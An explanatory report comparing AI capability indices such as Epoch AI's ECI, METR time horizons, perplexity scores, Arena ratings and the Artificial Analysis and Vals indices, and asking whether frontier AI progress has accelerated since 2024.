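Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which fixes the zero and the unit of the ECI. Ratios between ECI values have no meaning. GPT-5's value is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the ECI, but 46% higher on the original scale of Ho and colleagues, where the two models have 2.65 and 1.81. Comparisons between gaps do survive the conversion. On the original scale, the gap from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a quarter of the gap from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, and converting those values to ECI points leaves it a quarter. (One set of ECI values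 that Epoch AI published, from a different fit, puts it at about 22%.)

Two anchors cannot make equal steps equal in any outside sense, however. Consider a different scale:

new value = 130 + (4/3) × (2^((ECI − 130)/5) − 1).

It ranks every model in the same order as the ECI and gives both anchors the same values:

| ECI | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 | 170 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New scale | 130 | 134 | 150 | 214 | 470 |

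Equal steps of 10 have become steps of 4, 16, 64 and 256. If we redrew each benchmark's curve to match the new scale, the predicted scores would stay the same, as in the earlier example with unequal steps, so no benchmark result could show that the new scale is wrong.

The ECI is distinctive because its benchmark curves are logistic, so one more point always multiplies the odds on a given benchmark (the expected score divided by 1 minus that score) by the same factor, which is e raised to the benchmark's slope. With the slopes given earlier, the factor is 1.23 on ARC-AGI and 1.08 on WeirdML. Equal steps on the ECI are equal in this sense by construction, but any further meaning needs separate evidence.

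### Is the scale linear?

Epoch AI goes further in its FAQ, calling the scale linear and saying that, in theory, a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points, and that absolute values are meaningless by themselves.

Two forum posts from 2026 dispute claims of this kind. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (2026), Lizka Vaintrob argues that most benchmarks are grab-bags of tasks, which can rank models but cannot measure how much better one is than another. If a model suddenly solves 60 more of the 300 problems in FrontierMath, it may have become much better at mathematics or learned one trick that 60 similar problems needed. Vaintrob doubts that combining benchmarks solves this problem, because benchmark creators tend to make similar choices, so twenty benchmarks that show the same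 trend may provide only about as much evidence as three independent ones.

Lewis objects to the ECI itself. IQ tests place people on a bell curve by convention, so the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only by stipulation. The ECI's logistic curve likewise makes its steps equal by stipulation. Lewis adds that even a perfect scale of success on benchmark questions would measure the tendency to answer such questions correctly, and equal steps on it could still reflect different amounts of useful ability.

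The best reply is that many uses of an index don't require a true interval scale. The broad rise in capability hardly depends on the choice of curve, as Lewis accepts. Similarly, a ruler with unevenly spaced marks can still roughly measure long distances. People can also rank some gaps without a unit for them. For example, few would deny that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was bigger than the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1.

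Another defense, from the comments on Epoch AI's announcement of the index, is that a higher ECI requires progress on several benchmarks that other models find hard, whereas a longer METR time horizon requires only more consistent success at longer coding tasks. This is a good argument that the ECI is broader, but not that the index's steps are equal.

Temperature is a more hopeful precedent. Early thermometers disagreed about intervals because mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, and physicists settled the scale only after a long back-and-forth between theory and measurement. Lewis makes this comparison but notes that AI has few fixed points like the freezing and boiling points of water.

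So the claim that all 10-point jumps are equally impressive has no support beyond the model's assumptions. A point can still be useful if it translates into something familiar. For models near GPT-5, the rough conversions are:

| Quantity | Change per ECI point | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Odds on ARC-AGI | 23% higher | The logistic curve fits this benchmark |
| METR time horizon | 15% to 17% longer | The relation found for models up to GPT-5 continues |
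| Time at the frontier's pace | 26 days | The frontier gains a steady 14 points a year |
| Training compute | 23% to 42% more | All models gain from compute as LLaMA models did |

The first conversion describes a typical model, but individual models can differ greatly from it. In Epoch AI's data, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash and the plain mode of Claude Opus 4.1 both have an ECI of 138.6, but they scored 0.73 and 0.40 respectively on the mock mathematics competition.

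### METR's time horizon

METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can do. It times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs each model on the same tasks, and fits

probability of success = σ(α × (ln h − ln t)),

where t is the time a person needs, α is a slope and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and α is 1. Its chance of success is then 80% on a 15-minute task and 20% on a four-hour one. The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them.

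Ho and colleagues looked for a link between this measure and their own. They fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60% of the models in METR's data, and tested it on the rest. The result, with the horizon in minutes, was

horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58),

with an R² of 0.85. For GPT-4 (C = 1.60) this gives about 4 minutes, and for GPT-5 (C = 2.65) about three hours.

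The combined scale predicted horizons better than most single benchmarks. The same exercise with GPQA Diamond gave an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. For SWE-bench Verified the R² was negative, which means guessing the average horizon would have worked better. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but a high R² is easy to get with only about ten models.

The horizon doubles when 3.69C rises by ln 2, so a doubling takes 0.19 units of capability. The two anchor models are 0.84 units and 20 ECI points apart, so 0.19 units is about 4.5 points. Epoch AI gave a rule of thumb of 5 points per doubling when it launched the index.

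The same formula converts the frontier's pace of 0.55 units a year into a growth rate for horizons. Ho and colleagues give a doubling time of around 5 months in their text but about 4 months in a footnote. The footnote matches the formula, since 0.19/0.55 of a year is 4.1 months. A doubling time of 5 months would correspond to a gain of 0.45 units a year, the bottom of their 95% confidence interval.

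Small differences like this grow quickly outside the range of the data. Claude Fable 5.2 has an ECI of 174, 24 points above GPT-5. Its horizon would be about 120 hours at 4.5 points per doubling and about 84 hours at 5. Both figures are extrapolations. Ho and colleagues forecast a horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The forecast appears to use 168-hour weeks. In 40-hour working weeks, the same horizon would be about 71 weeks.

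Time horizons are measured in hours, which have a true zero, and Vaintrob is less worried about them than about most benchmarks because they estimate a real-world quantity. Lewis shows what follows if the horizon is also treated as a ratio scale of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719, so the step between them would be larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the step is 1.3 doublings, which is much easier to believe.

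Lewis suspects that the exponential growth comes partly from how long people take on hard tasks. The time a person needs rises steeply as a task approaches the limit of their ability, so equal gains in a model's ability would multiply the horizon. The horizon also depends on who is timed. METR found that its own engineers were about ten times faster than outside testers on tasks taken from maintaining METR's code. If people were ten times faster on every task, all horizons would shrink by the same factor and the doubling time would stay the same, but it would change if experience helps more on long tasks than on short ones.

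The agreement between the ECI and METR's logarithmic horizon is therefore weaker evidence for Epoch AI's claim of linearity than it seems. Both measures come from logistic models and rise with almost any kind of progress.

### Months behind the frontier

A gap in points can also be expressed as time, which is how analysts often describe the lag of open or Chinese models. One way is to divide the gap by the yearly rate of progress. Kimi K2, an open Chinese model released in July 2025, has an ECI of 134.9 in Epoch AI's data, while the leading entry at the time, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, had 146.2. At 14 points a year, the gap of 11.4 points is a lag of just under ten months. The other way is to find when a model first passed 134.9. OpenAI's o1-mini did so in September 2024, exactly ten months before Kimi K2.

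The answers can also differ. DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025 with an ECI of 138.0, 2.8 points behind the leader, o1. At the same pace, that gap equals 2.4 months. But o1 was the first model to pass 138.0, and OpenAI had released it only 34 days before DeepSeek-R1.

Looking up the date requires only the order of the models, so it gives the same answer on the ECI and on the stretched scale above. This makes it the most robust of these translations. It still depends on when companies release their models, and it can't date a model that is ahead of all others. To say that a new leader is "three months ahead", an analyst has to extend the trend line, which again assumes a constant pace.

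Short lags are also within the margin of error. In Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend*, GPT-5.2 Pro has a value of 155.1 with an interval 4.2 points wide, which is equivalent to nearly four months of progress. GPT-5.3 Codex, released eight weeks later, is 1.2 points higher.

### Training compute

A developer can raise a model's capability by training it with more compute or by using that compute better. Ho and colleagues separate the two with the formula

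C = k × ln F + b,

where F is the number of operations used in training, k is the gain from more compute, and b reflects the quality of the training methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models within a family share methods and data and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. On the ECI, ten times as much compute would then be worth about 9 points.

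Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To hold capability constant, a developer could thus cut compute by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Across the three families, however, the estimates range from 1 to 50:

| Family | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 times (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 times (1 to 10) |
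| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 times (7 to 50) |

The range is so wide because k affects the result twice. A smaller k means that compute helps less, so better methods must explain more of the observed progress and b rises faster. The formula then divides this faster rate by the smaller k and puts the result in an exponent. Each k is also estimated from only four models. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 estimate but found no strong reason to drop it.

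The conversion also assumes that k is the same at every scale and for every method. New methods might help more in large training runs than in small ones, but Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test this. F also excludes the compute that reasoning models use while answering, so a rise of 9 points from o1's kind of reasoning does not mean that OpenAI used ten times as much compute to train the model.

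### Human levels

Reference points based on people would be easier to understand than any of these. Laura Domenech of the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab proposed some in *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*. The method uses published human scores on the benchmarks to place groups of people, such as domain experts, on the same scale as the models.

A single scale doesn't measure people well, though, which is why the lab later built its four-axis index. If a group of people scored 0.95 on ARC-AGI and 0.20 on WeirdML, two benchmarks with the same estimated difficulty, the first score would imply an ECI of about 159 and the second about 128. Any single value between the two would mostly reflect which benchmarks the group had taken.

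Labels that name a human level can also mislead. Domenech warns that a model at "Domain Expert level" on a benchmark cannot necessarily replace experts in their work. And a model that beats every group of people on every test has no human reference point above it.

The OECD uses levels instead of points. With more than 50 outside experts, it defined nine AI Capability Indicators, each with five levels up to full human equivalence. When it introduced them, it placed AI systems at levels 2 to 3. The levels have written descriptions, so readers can interpret them easily without assuming that the steps are equal, but they are too coarse to measure a year's progress.

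### Perplexity, a measure that needs no linking

Some measures avoid linking because every model can take the same test. The main candidate is how well a base model, meaning a model before any training for particular uses, predicts text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

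log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N.

Developers also call this the loss. Lower is better, and 0 would mean perfect prediction.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed a perplexity score as a shared measure of progress and published the company's own figures. On code from OpenAI's internal codebase that the models had not trained on, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct token. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 (40%), and a recent model that began to solve open problems in mathematics scored about 0.76 (47%). Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70. He also wants developers to agree on limits that they would not cross until they can monitor AI behavior better. He set no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score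 to Set AI Safety Limits*.

Although this series has no missing scores, weights or anchor models, its unit is no easier to interpret than an ECI point. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which value. An older objection, quoted in the discussion of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage*, is that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text.

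The true zero doesn't help much either, because no model can reach it. Text is partly unpredictable, and nobody knows how much. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed 37% of the avoidable error if the lowest possible value on OpenAI's code were 0.50, and 71% if it were 0.70. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach that lowest value, so he doesn't treat equal improvements in perplexity as equal gains in intelligence.

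Perplexity also does not capture capabilities that developers add after the first stage of training. Reasoning step by step, for example, makes a model far more capable but does not improve its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. On the ECI, GPT-5.2 Pro is about 29 points above GPT-4. A safety limit based on perplexity alone would have reflected almost none of that rise.

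*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that, even for prediction, lower perplexity does not always mean more correct answers. Suppose each question has two possible answers. One model gives the right answer a probability of 0.60 on every question, so it is always correct and has a log-perplexity of 0.51. Another gives the right answer 0.99 on nine questions out of ten and 0.40 on the tenth. It is correct only 90% of the time, but its log-perplexity is lower, at 0.10, because its greater confidence on the nine outweighs the mistake.

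Comparing log-perplexities between companies raises some of the same problems that linking is meant to solve, because companies divide text into tokens differently. If two models give a whole passage the same probability, but one divides it into 300 tokens and the other into 400, their log-perplexities per token might be 0.80 and 0.60. Dividing by the number of bytes instead of the number of tokens removes this difference. Microsoft avoided the problem by using OpenAI's test data and the same tokens, and reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

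The test data matter too. OpenAI left GPT-2 and GPT-3 out of the series because, given their training data, how well they predict code is a poor measure of their general ability. If a developer trained its models on more code than its rivals did, those models would likewise look better on this test than on one made of ordinary prose.

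## Do the published indices agree?

The published indices usually rank two models in the same order when the gap between them is large, but they often rank the leading models differently. An index's results can also differ from those of its own previous version, sometimes more than from those of a competing index.

The ECI, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and the Vals Index all had new values in November 2026. Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional tasks, publishes the Vals Index. LiveBench, which averages scores on questions that its creators regularly replace, was still ranking new models in June. Arena is a website that rates models by visitors' votes. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed the "AGI score" in October 2025 and gave values for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

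| Index | Contents | Weights | Missing scores | Who tests | Unit | When contents change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 59 benchmarks | Follow from the fit | Allowed, with a minimum of four scores | Epoch AI, leaderboards, developers | Points, with GPT-5 at 150 | Epoch AI refits all values together |
| Artificial Analysis v5.0.1 | 9 tests | 25% for each of four categories | No total, or an estimate | Artificial Analysis | 0 to 100 | New version, no link |
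| Arena | Visitors' own prompts | Follow from the votes | Allowed, if models share opponents | Visitors | Elo-style points | Arena refits the ratings |
| LiveBench | Questions on reasoning, coding, mathematics and other subjects | Equal for each category | Needs every category | LiveBench | 0 to 100 | New release, no link |
| Vals Index v2.2 | 8 benchmarks in four sectors | Each sector's share of US GDP | Needs all eight | Vals AI | 0 to 100 | New version, no link |
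| AGI score | Ten cognitive domains | 10% each | An absent ability scores 0 | Hendrycks and colleagues | Percent | Domains stay, tests can change |

The Center for AI Safety's dashboard is not in the table because it shows separate results for text, vision and safety instead of one number per model.

### Inside the Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis published nine versions of its index in 2026. None of the ten tests in January's version 4.0 is still in the index in its original form. Version 5.0.1, from November, has these contents:

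| Category | Tests and their share of the index |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

The categories overlap. Terminal-Bench and Terminal-Bench-Science both require a model to use a computer's command line, and together they make up a quarter of the index. AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 factual questions, contributes 10% of the index for accuracy and 5% for avoiding false answers. A model that declined every question would still earn those 5 points.

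AA-Briefcase gives agents 91 tasks from business projects that last several weeks. Its result is an Elo rating, which Artificial Analysis converts to a number between 0 and 1 with

(Elo − 500)/2000,

cutting off anything outside that range. A rating of 1,500 becomes 0.50 and contributes 7.5 points to the index, and another 100 Elo points would add 0.75. Artificial Analysis freezes a model's rating when the model joins the index, so later models can't change its contribution.

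Scoring rules can matter as much as weights. AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit for business workflows, but a task scores zero if the model breaks a rule. Artificial Analysis reported in September that GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% under this system but completed only 41.6% of the workflows. Grok 4.6 is second on partial credit, with 66.7%, but the next-highest reported completion rate after Astra's is Claude Fable 5.1's, at 32.1%.

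### Ratings from votes

Arena shows a visitor two answers to the same prompt without naming the models, and the visitor picks the better one. A Bradley-Terry model turns these votes into ratings. If two models have ratings R₁ and R₂, the first wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

A model rated 1,500 should therefore beat one rated 1,460 in about 56% of votes (1/(1 + 10^(−0.1)) ≈ 0.56). Chess ratings use the same formula, but a traditional Elo system updates ratings after each game, while a Bradley-Terry fit finds the ratings that make the full set of votes most likely.

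Suppose model A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 60 of 100 against C. Each result implies a gap of 70 points, so A should win about 69% of votes against C, even if no visitor has compared them. Arena can therefore link old and new models much as the ECI does. But Arena measures preference, and visitors may prefer a confident, well-formatted answer to a more accurate one. The mix of prompts also changes with the visitors.

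Artificial Analysis uses an extended version, called Crowd-BT, for AA-Briefcase, where AI judges take the place of visitors. It gives judges a reliability η, so the chance that a judge prefers the first model is

ηP + (1 − η)(1 − P).

If one model is 200 points stronger than another, perfectly reliable judges would prefer it 76% of the time, but judges with a reliability of 0.9 would prefer it only 71% of the time. An index builder who ignored the judges' mistakes would estimate a gap of 154 points instead of 200. According to Artificial Analysis, switching to Crowd-BT changed the ratings but largely preserved the order of the models.

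### Ten cognitive domains

Hendrycks and colleagues based the AGI score on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from human intelligence test results. The score covers ten domains: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. Each domain contributes up to 10 percentage points. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

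The AGI score's equal weights limit what any one strength can add. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics but 0 for storing long-term memories, so a model that was better at mathematics but still had no such memory would score no higher. The Artificial Analysis index has nearly the opposite bias. Its AA-Briefcase tasks belong to projects several weeks long, but a model does each task in a separate run, without access to its own earlier work. A breakthrough in long-term memory could therefore add 10 points to a model's AGI score but almost nothing to its AA-Briefcase result.

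### One model, three scores

When OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave its score on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index as 61.2. Within a week, the company had moved to version 4.3 and Astra stood at 53. After the move to version 5 in October, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* listed it at 57. The model was the same throughout. Five models have published scores on both September versions:

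| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 53 | −12.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 51 | −12.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 50 | −12.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 | −8.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 47 | −13.9 |

All five fell because the new tests are harder. Version 4.2, an intermediate step, dropped GPQA Diamond, which Artificial Analysis (2026) considered saturated, and added GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about long documents. Astra scores 96% on GPQA Diamond and 31% on GDP.pdf, so each percentage point of weight moved from the old test to the new one lowers Astra's index value by 0.65.

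No constant can convert one version into the other. Scores fell by 11.8 points on average, but subtracting that from the old scores would put Astra at 49.4 and Sol at 49.1, and they got 53 and 47. The rank correlation between the two versions is 0.56, because Astra rises from fourth place to a tie for first. The correlation would be higher across a wider range of models than these five, which have similar scores, but readers mostly consult an index to compare models like these.

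The revision also changed how Astra compared with Sol. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* relayed the first assessment, that the two performed about equally well on the Intelligence Index. Days later, Astra was 6 points ahead. If the current Elo conversion applied then, about 3.4 of those points come from the four tests that Artificial Analysis had just introduced: 1.9 from Terminal-Bench 4.0, 0.7 from AA-Briefcase, and 0.4 each from AutomationBench-AA and GDP.pdf. Another 2 points come from AA-Omniscience, which was already in the index. Artificial Analysis found that Astra's hallucination rate on that test was 51%, compared with 92% for Sol.

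Version 4.1.1 agreed better with Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, which ranked the same five models in the same order in early September. When the company revised that index too, Astra again rose to a tie with Fable 5.1. Both revised indices include Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which Astra does especially well. Two indices can therefore agree because they share a test, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

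Fixed thresholds fail for the same reason. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) wrote that the number of companies with a model scoring 51 or above had risen from two to six in six weeks. On version 4.3 of its index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model that scored that high, although the other four companies had not got worse at building models.

Earlier revisions caused similar breaks. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reports that version 4.0 cut the top score from 73 to 50. On June 16, AI Updates' *AI Benchmark Report* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 65, probably from version 4.0, while Artificial Analysis (2026) listed it at 60 on the new version 4.1. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported slightly higher scores after improving how it marked answers and updating one of the tests.

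Without a link, older models also disappear from the comparison. The machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) records the index in a gallery of 110 model designs. On November 2, Artificial Analysis had pages for 87 of them but overall scores under version 5.0 for only 15. Raschka keeps the version 4.3.2 scores in a separate field and records a date for each set of scores.

The ECI handles new benchmarks differently. In July, Bogaart and colleagues reported that Epoch AI had added seven benchmarks to it. Old and new models stayed on one scale, but old values shifted slightly.

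### A winner that depends on the weights

Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026) measures agents' performance in four sectors and weights each by its share of US GDP:

index = (8.0 × finance + 5.6 × coding + 1.2 × legal + 0.5 × tax)/15.3.

Finance therefore has 52% of the weight, coding 37%, legal work 8% and tax 3%. The coding weight is rough because it is based on the share of the whole information sector, which includes much more than software. Vals AI calls the weighting a "vast oversimplification" but a useful proxy.

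Claude Fable 5.2 led on November 25, 2026, with 70.06. Vals AI also publishes results on every benchmark for the top 15 models, so it is easy to see what happens if the four sectors count equally:

| Model | Finance | Coding | Legal | Tax | Vals Index (rank) | Equal weights (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.5 | 78.2 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 70.06 (1) | 52.3 (8) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.6 | 77.5 | 29.3 | 42.0 | 69.45 (2) | 55.1 (6) |
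| Gemini 4 Neon | 72.6 | 72.5 | 38.0 | 54.9 | 69.23 (3) | 59.5 (1) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 68.4 | 75.1 | 29.6 | 24.3 | 66.36 (8) | 49.3 (11) |

With equal weights, Fable 5.2 drops to eighth place and Gemini models take the top four. Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between the two weightings is 0.73. The leader's position depends on the choice of weights, which has little to do with how capable the models are. Equal weights are not better, since they give tax work as much influence as finance.

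The sectors rank these models very differently. Among the top 15 models, coding and legal scores have a rank correlation of about −0.3. The correlation is this low partly because a model that is weak at both would not be in the top 15. It would probably be higher across all 43 models on the leaderboard.

Vals AI has also changed the contents of its Vals Index often. It removed legal work in May 2026 because the only legal benchmark was saturated, brought it back with two new benchmarks in August, and added tax in September. It warns that scores from version 2.1 onwards are lower than before because it adopted Terminal-Bench 4.0.

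### Comparing different publishers

Seven models are ranked on both the Vals Index and version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index. The Artificial Analysis scores for Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 come from LLMBase's *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)*, which republishes them, and are probably from a minor revision of version 4.3. The announcement of version 4.3 places GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 above GLM-5.3 Flash but doesn't give their scores, so those two share a rank here.

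| Model | Artificial Analysis v4.3, September 2026 (rank) | Vals Index v2.2, November 25, 2026 (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 57.6 (1) | 68.70 (2) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56.0 (2) | 69.45 (1) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 (3) | 63.55 (3) |
| GLM-5.3 | above 42 (4.5) | 58.40 (4) |
| Kimi K3 | above 42 (4.5) | 50.95 (5) |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 42 (6) | 49.48 (7) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 36 (7) | 50.81 (6) |

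The rank correlation is 0.92, which is high mainly because the models span a wide range. The rankings differ only in two pairs of neighboring models, which swap places.

The reversal at the top comes from the coding tests. Sonnet 5.5 leads Opus 5.5 by 2.7 points in the coding sector of the Vals Index, which puts it 1.0 point ahead in the overall index, and the other three sectors reduce that lead by about 0.2. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the only coding test that both indices use, Opus scores slightly higher, at 65.2% against 64.1%. Sonnet's whole advantage comes from two benchmarks that Artificial Analysis does not include, one on building applications and one on moving software to other programming languages.

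Differences in testing seem to matter less. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra scored 57.9% in OpenAI's own run, 59.1% in Artificial Analysis's and 59.6% in Vals AI's. Claude Fable 5.1's results differed more, with 55.8% from OpenAI and 52.0% from Artificial Analysis. At a weight of 10%, even that difference would move the index by only 0.4 points.

The indices disagree more about the size of the gaps between models than about their order. At the start of November, Mistral Large 4 scored 26.0 on version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index, 31 points behind Astra. On the Vals Index, it is only 9 points behind. One reason is that science makes up a quarter of the Artificial Analysis index but is absent from the Vals Index, and Raschka calculates a science score of 13.0 for Mistral Large 4. Another is that the coding tests in version 5.0 are harder, and Mistral Large 4 scores only 18.9 on them.

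The other indices show the same pattern. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on both the ECI and the Vals Index in November. In June, Claude Fable 5 led the Artificial Analysis index but came fourth on LiveBench, with an average of 78.31. Its LiveBench scores were 93.90 in mathematics, 87.25 in reasoning and 78.57 in coding, according to AI Updates. All three are above its average, so it must have fallen behind in LiveBench's other categories.

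Small leads may also be luck. Vals AI calculates a standard error for each component and Vals AI combines these according to the weights. If the components' errors are independent, the result is

SE = √(w₁²SE₁² + w₂²SE₂² + …).

If the standard error were 1.5 points for finance and for coding, and 3 points for legal work and for tax, the index would have a standard error of about 1 point, which is larger than the 0.8 points separating the top three models.

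A reader could try to settle such disagreements by averaging the indices. Vyas does this on a personal website, combining the ECI, the Artificial Analysis index, a Vals index that includes images, and ARC-AGI-2. The ECI gets more weight when its interval for a model is narrow. For a model without an ECI value, the other three get weights of 40%, 40% and 20%.

An average of several indices is less sensitive to one publisher's choices, but its series breaks whenever one of them changes version. It can also count the same test more than once. Terminal-Bench 4.0 makes up 10% of the current Artificial Analysis index and about 12% of the Vals Index, so a model that is unusually good at that test scores higher on both.

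## Has AI progress sped up, and can an index tell?

Four analyses of the ECI, all from Epoch AI or its researchers, find that the best models have improved faster since 2024 than before. They describe the change either as a faster pace across the whole field or as a new kind of model taking the lead and improving faster than the old kind ever did.

### A bend in April 2024

Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines, joined at a breakpoint, to the models that were the most capable when released. They estimated both the breakpoint and the slopes from the data. The fit put the break in April 2024, with capability rising by 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after it, or 1.95 times as fast. They had decided to count an acceleration as detected only if the ratio of the slopes exceeded 2, so by their own rule they narrowly failed to detect one.

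Epoch AI repeated the exercise on the ECI with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which set a record. It tried 5,000 possible breakpoints, and April 8, 2024 gave the smallest squared errors. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after, a ratio of 1.85, which Epoch AI's summary reports as a "90% acceleration". The 90% interval for the ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Ho and colleagues' slopes are similar, at about 8.4 and 16.4 points a year on the ECI's scale. This agreement is weak confirmation, because both analyses use largely the same scores and the same method.

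A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared them using the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the stricter Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which both penalize extra parameters. The bent line scored better on both. The AIC values imply an evidence ratio of 13.5 to 1 in its favor, but with only 17 data points, statisticians usually apply a small-sample correction, which reduces the ratio to about 4 to 1. When Epoch AI resampled the 17 records 2,000 times, the bent line scored better 90% of the time on AIC and about 80% on BIC.

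The slope before the break depends on six models. Four of them date from 2021 and early 2022, and their ECI values have 90% intervals between 18 and 33 points wide. The other two, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were released almost a year apart and differ by less than one point. Epoch AI reports that leaving out the models from before 2023 doesn't substantially change its conclusions, but doing so leaves only GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus before the break. The slope after the break has much better support, from 11 records in 20 months.

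METR's time horizons also grew faster from 2024. Ho and colleagues cite a fall in the doubling time from seven months to four, which is a 75% acceleration. Epoch AI fitted METR's data itself and found a 40% acceleration starting in October 2024.

### One bent line or two separate lines?

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on September 12, 2024, five months after the estimated break. These models work through a problem at length before answering. If they caused the acceleration, the bent line puts the break too early, since even the late end of its interval falls three weeks before their release.

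In September 2026 Epoch AI described the trend differently. It fitted separate lines, which don't have to meet, to the record-setting reasoning and non-reasoning models. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the non-reasoning line by 6. On the day o1-mini came out, the non-reasoning line stood at 132.6 and the reasoning line at 137.3, so reasoning also brought a one-time jump of 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the old pace.

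The jump explains the early date. A bent line can't jump, so it has to steepen earlier to reach the level of the reasoning models. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models, extended backwards, crosses the older trend line in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model existed. A fitted line that must connect the two trends will therefore tend to bend too early.

| | One bent line | Two separate lines |
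|---|---|---|
| Earlier pace | 8.3 points a year | 6 points a year |
| Later pace | 15.5 points a year | 14 points a year |
| What changed | The pace, in April 2024 | A jump of 4.7 points in September 2024, and a faster pace |
| Models used | 17 overall records, 2021 to 2025 | 13 reasoning and 10 other records, 2023 to 2026 |

The two fits also use different models. Five of the ten models on the older line came out after o1-mini, including GPT-4.5. None of them set an overall record, so a bent line through the overall records leaves them out. They show that models without reasoning kept improving at about their old pace, which the bent line can't reveal. (The groups are less clean than the names suggest, since Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model.)

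A total can speed up in the same way even if none of its parts do. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, used the revenue of leading AI companies as a check that doesn't involve benchmarks. Their combined revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8 times when he wrote. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing at a fairly steady 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic's at about 10 times. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and triples it every year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold every year, their total goes from 11 to 40, 190 and 1,270. The total's annual growth rises from 3.6 to 4.8 to 6.7 times, even though each company grows at a constant rate.

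Frontier AI progress sped up under either description, but the two imply different forecasts. If the two-line description is right, the pace should stay near 14 points a year until another new kind of model arrives, which could bring a second jump. Ho and colleagues show how such a change can make a forecast too low. Extending the trend from the start of September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's models, and every model that set a record that year was a reasoning model.

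### Four measures and eight curves

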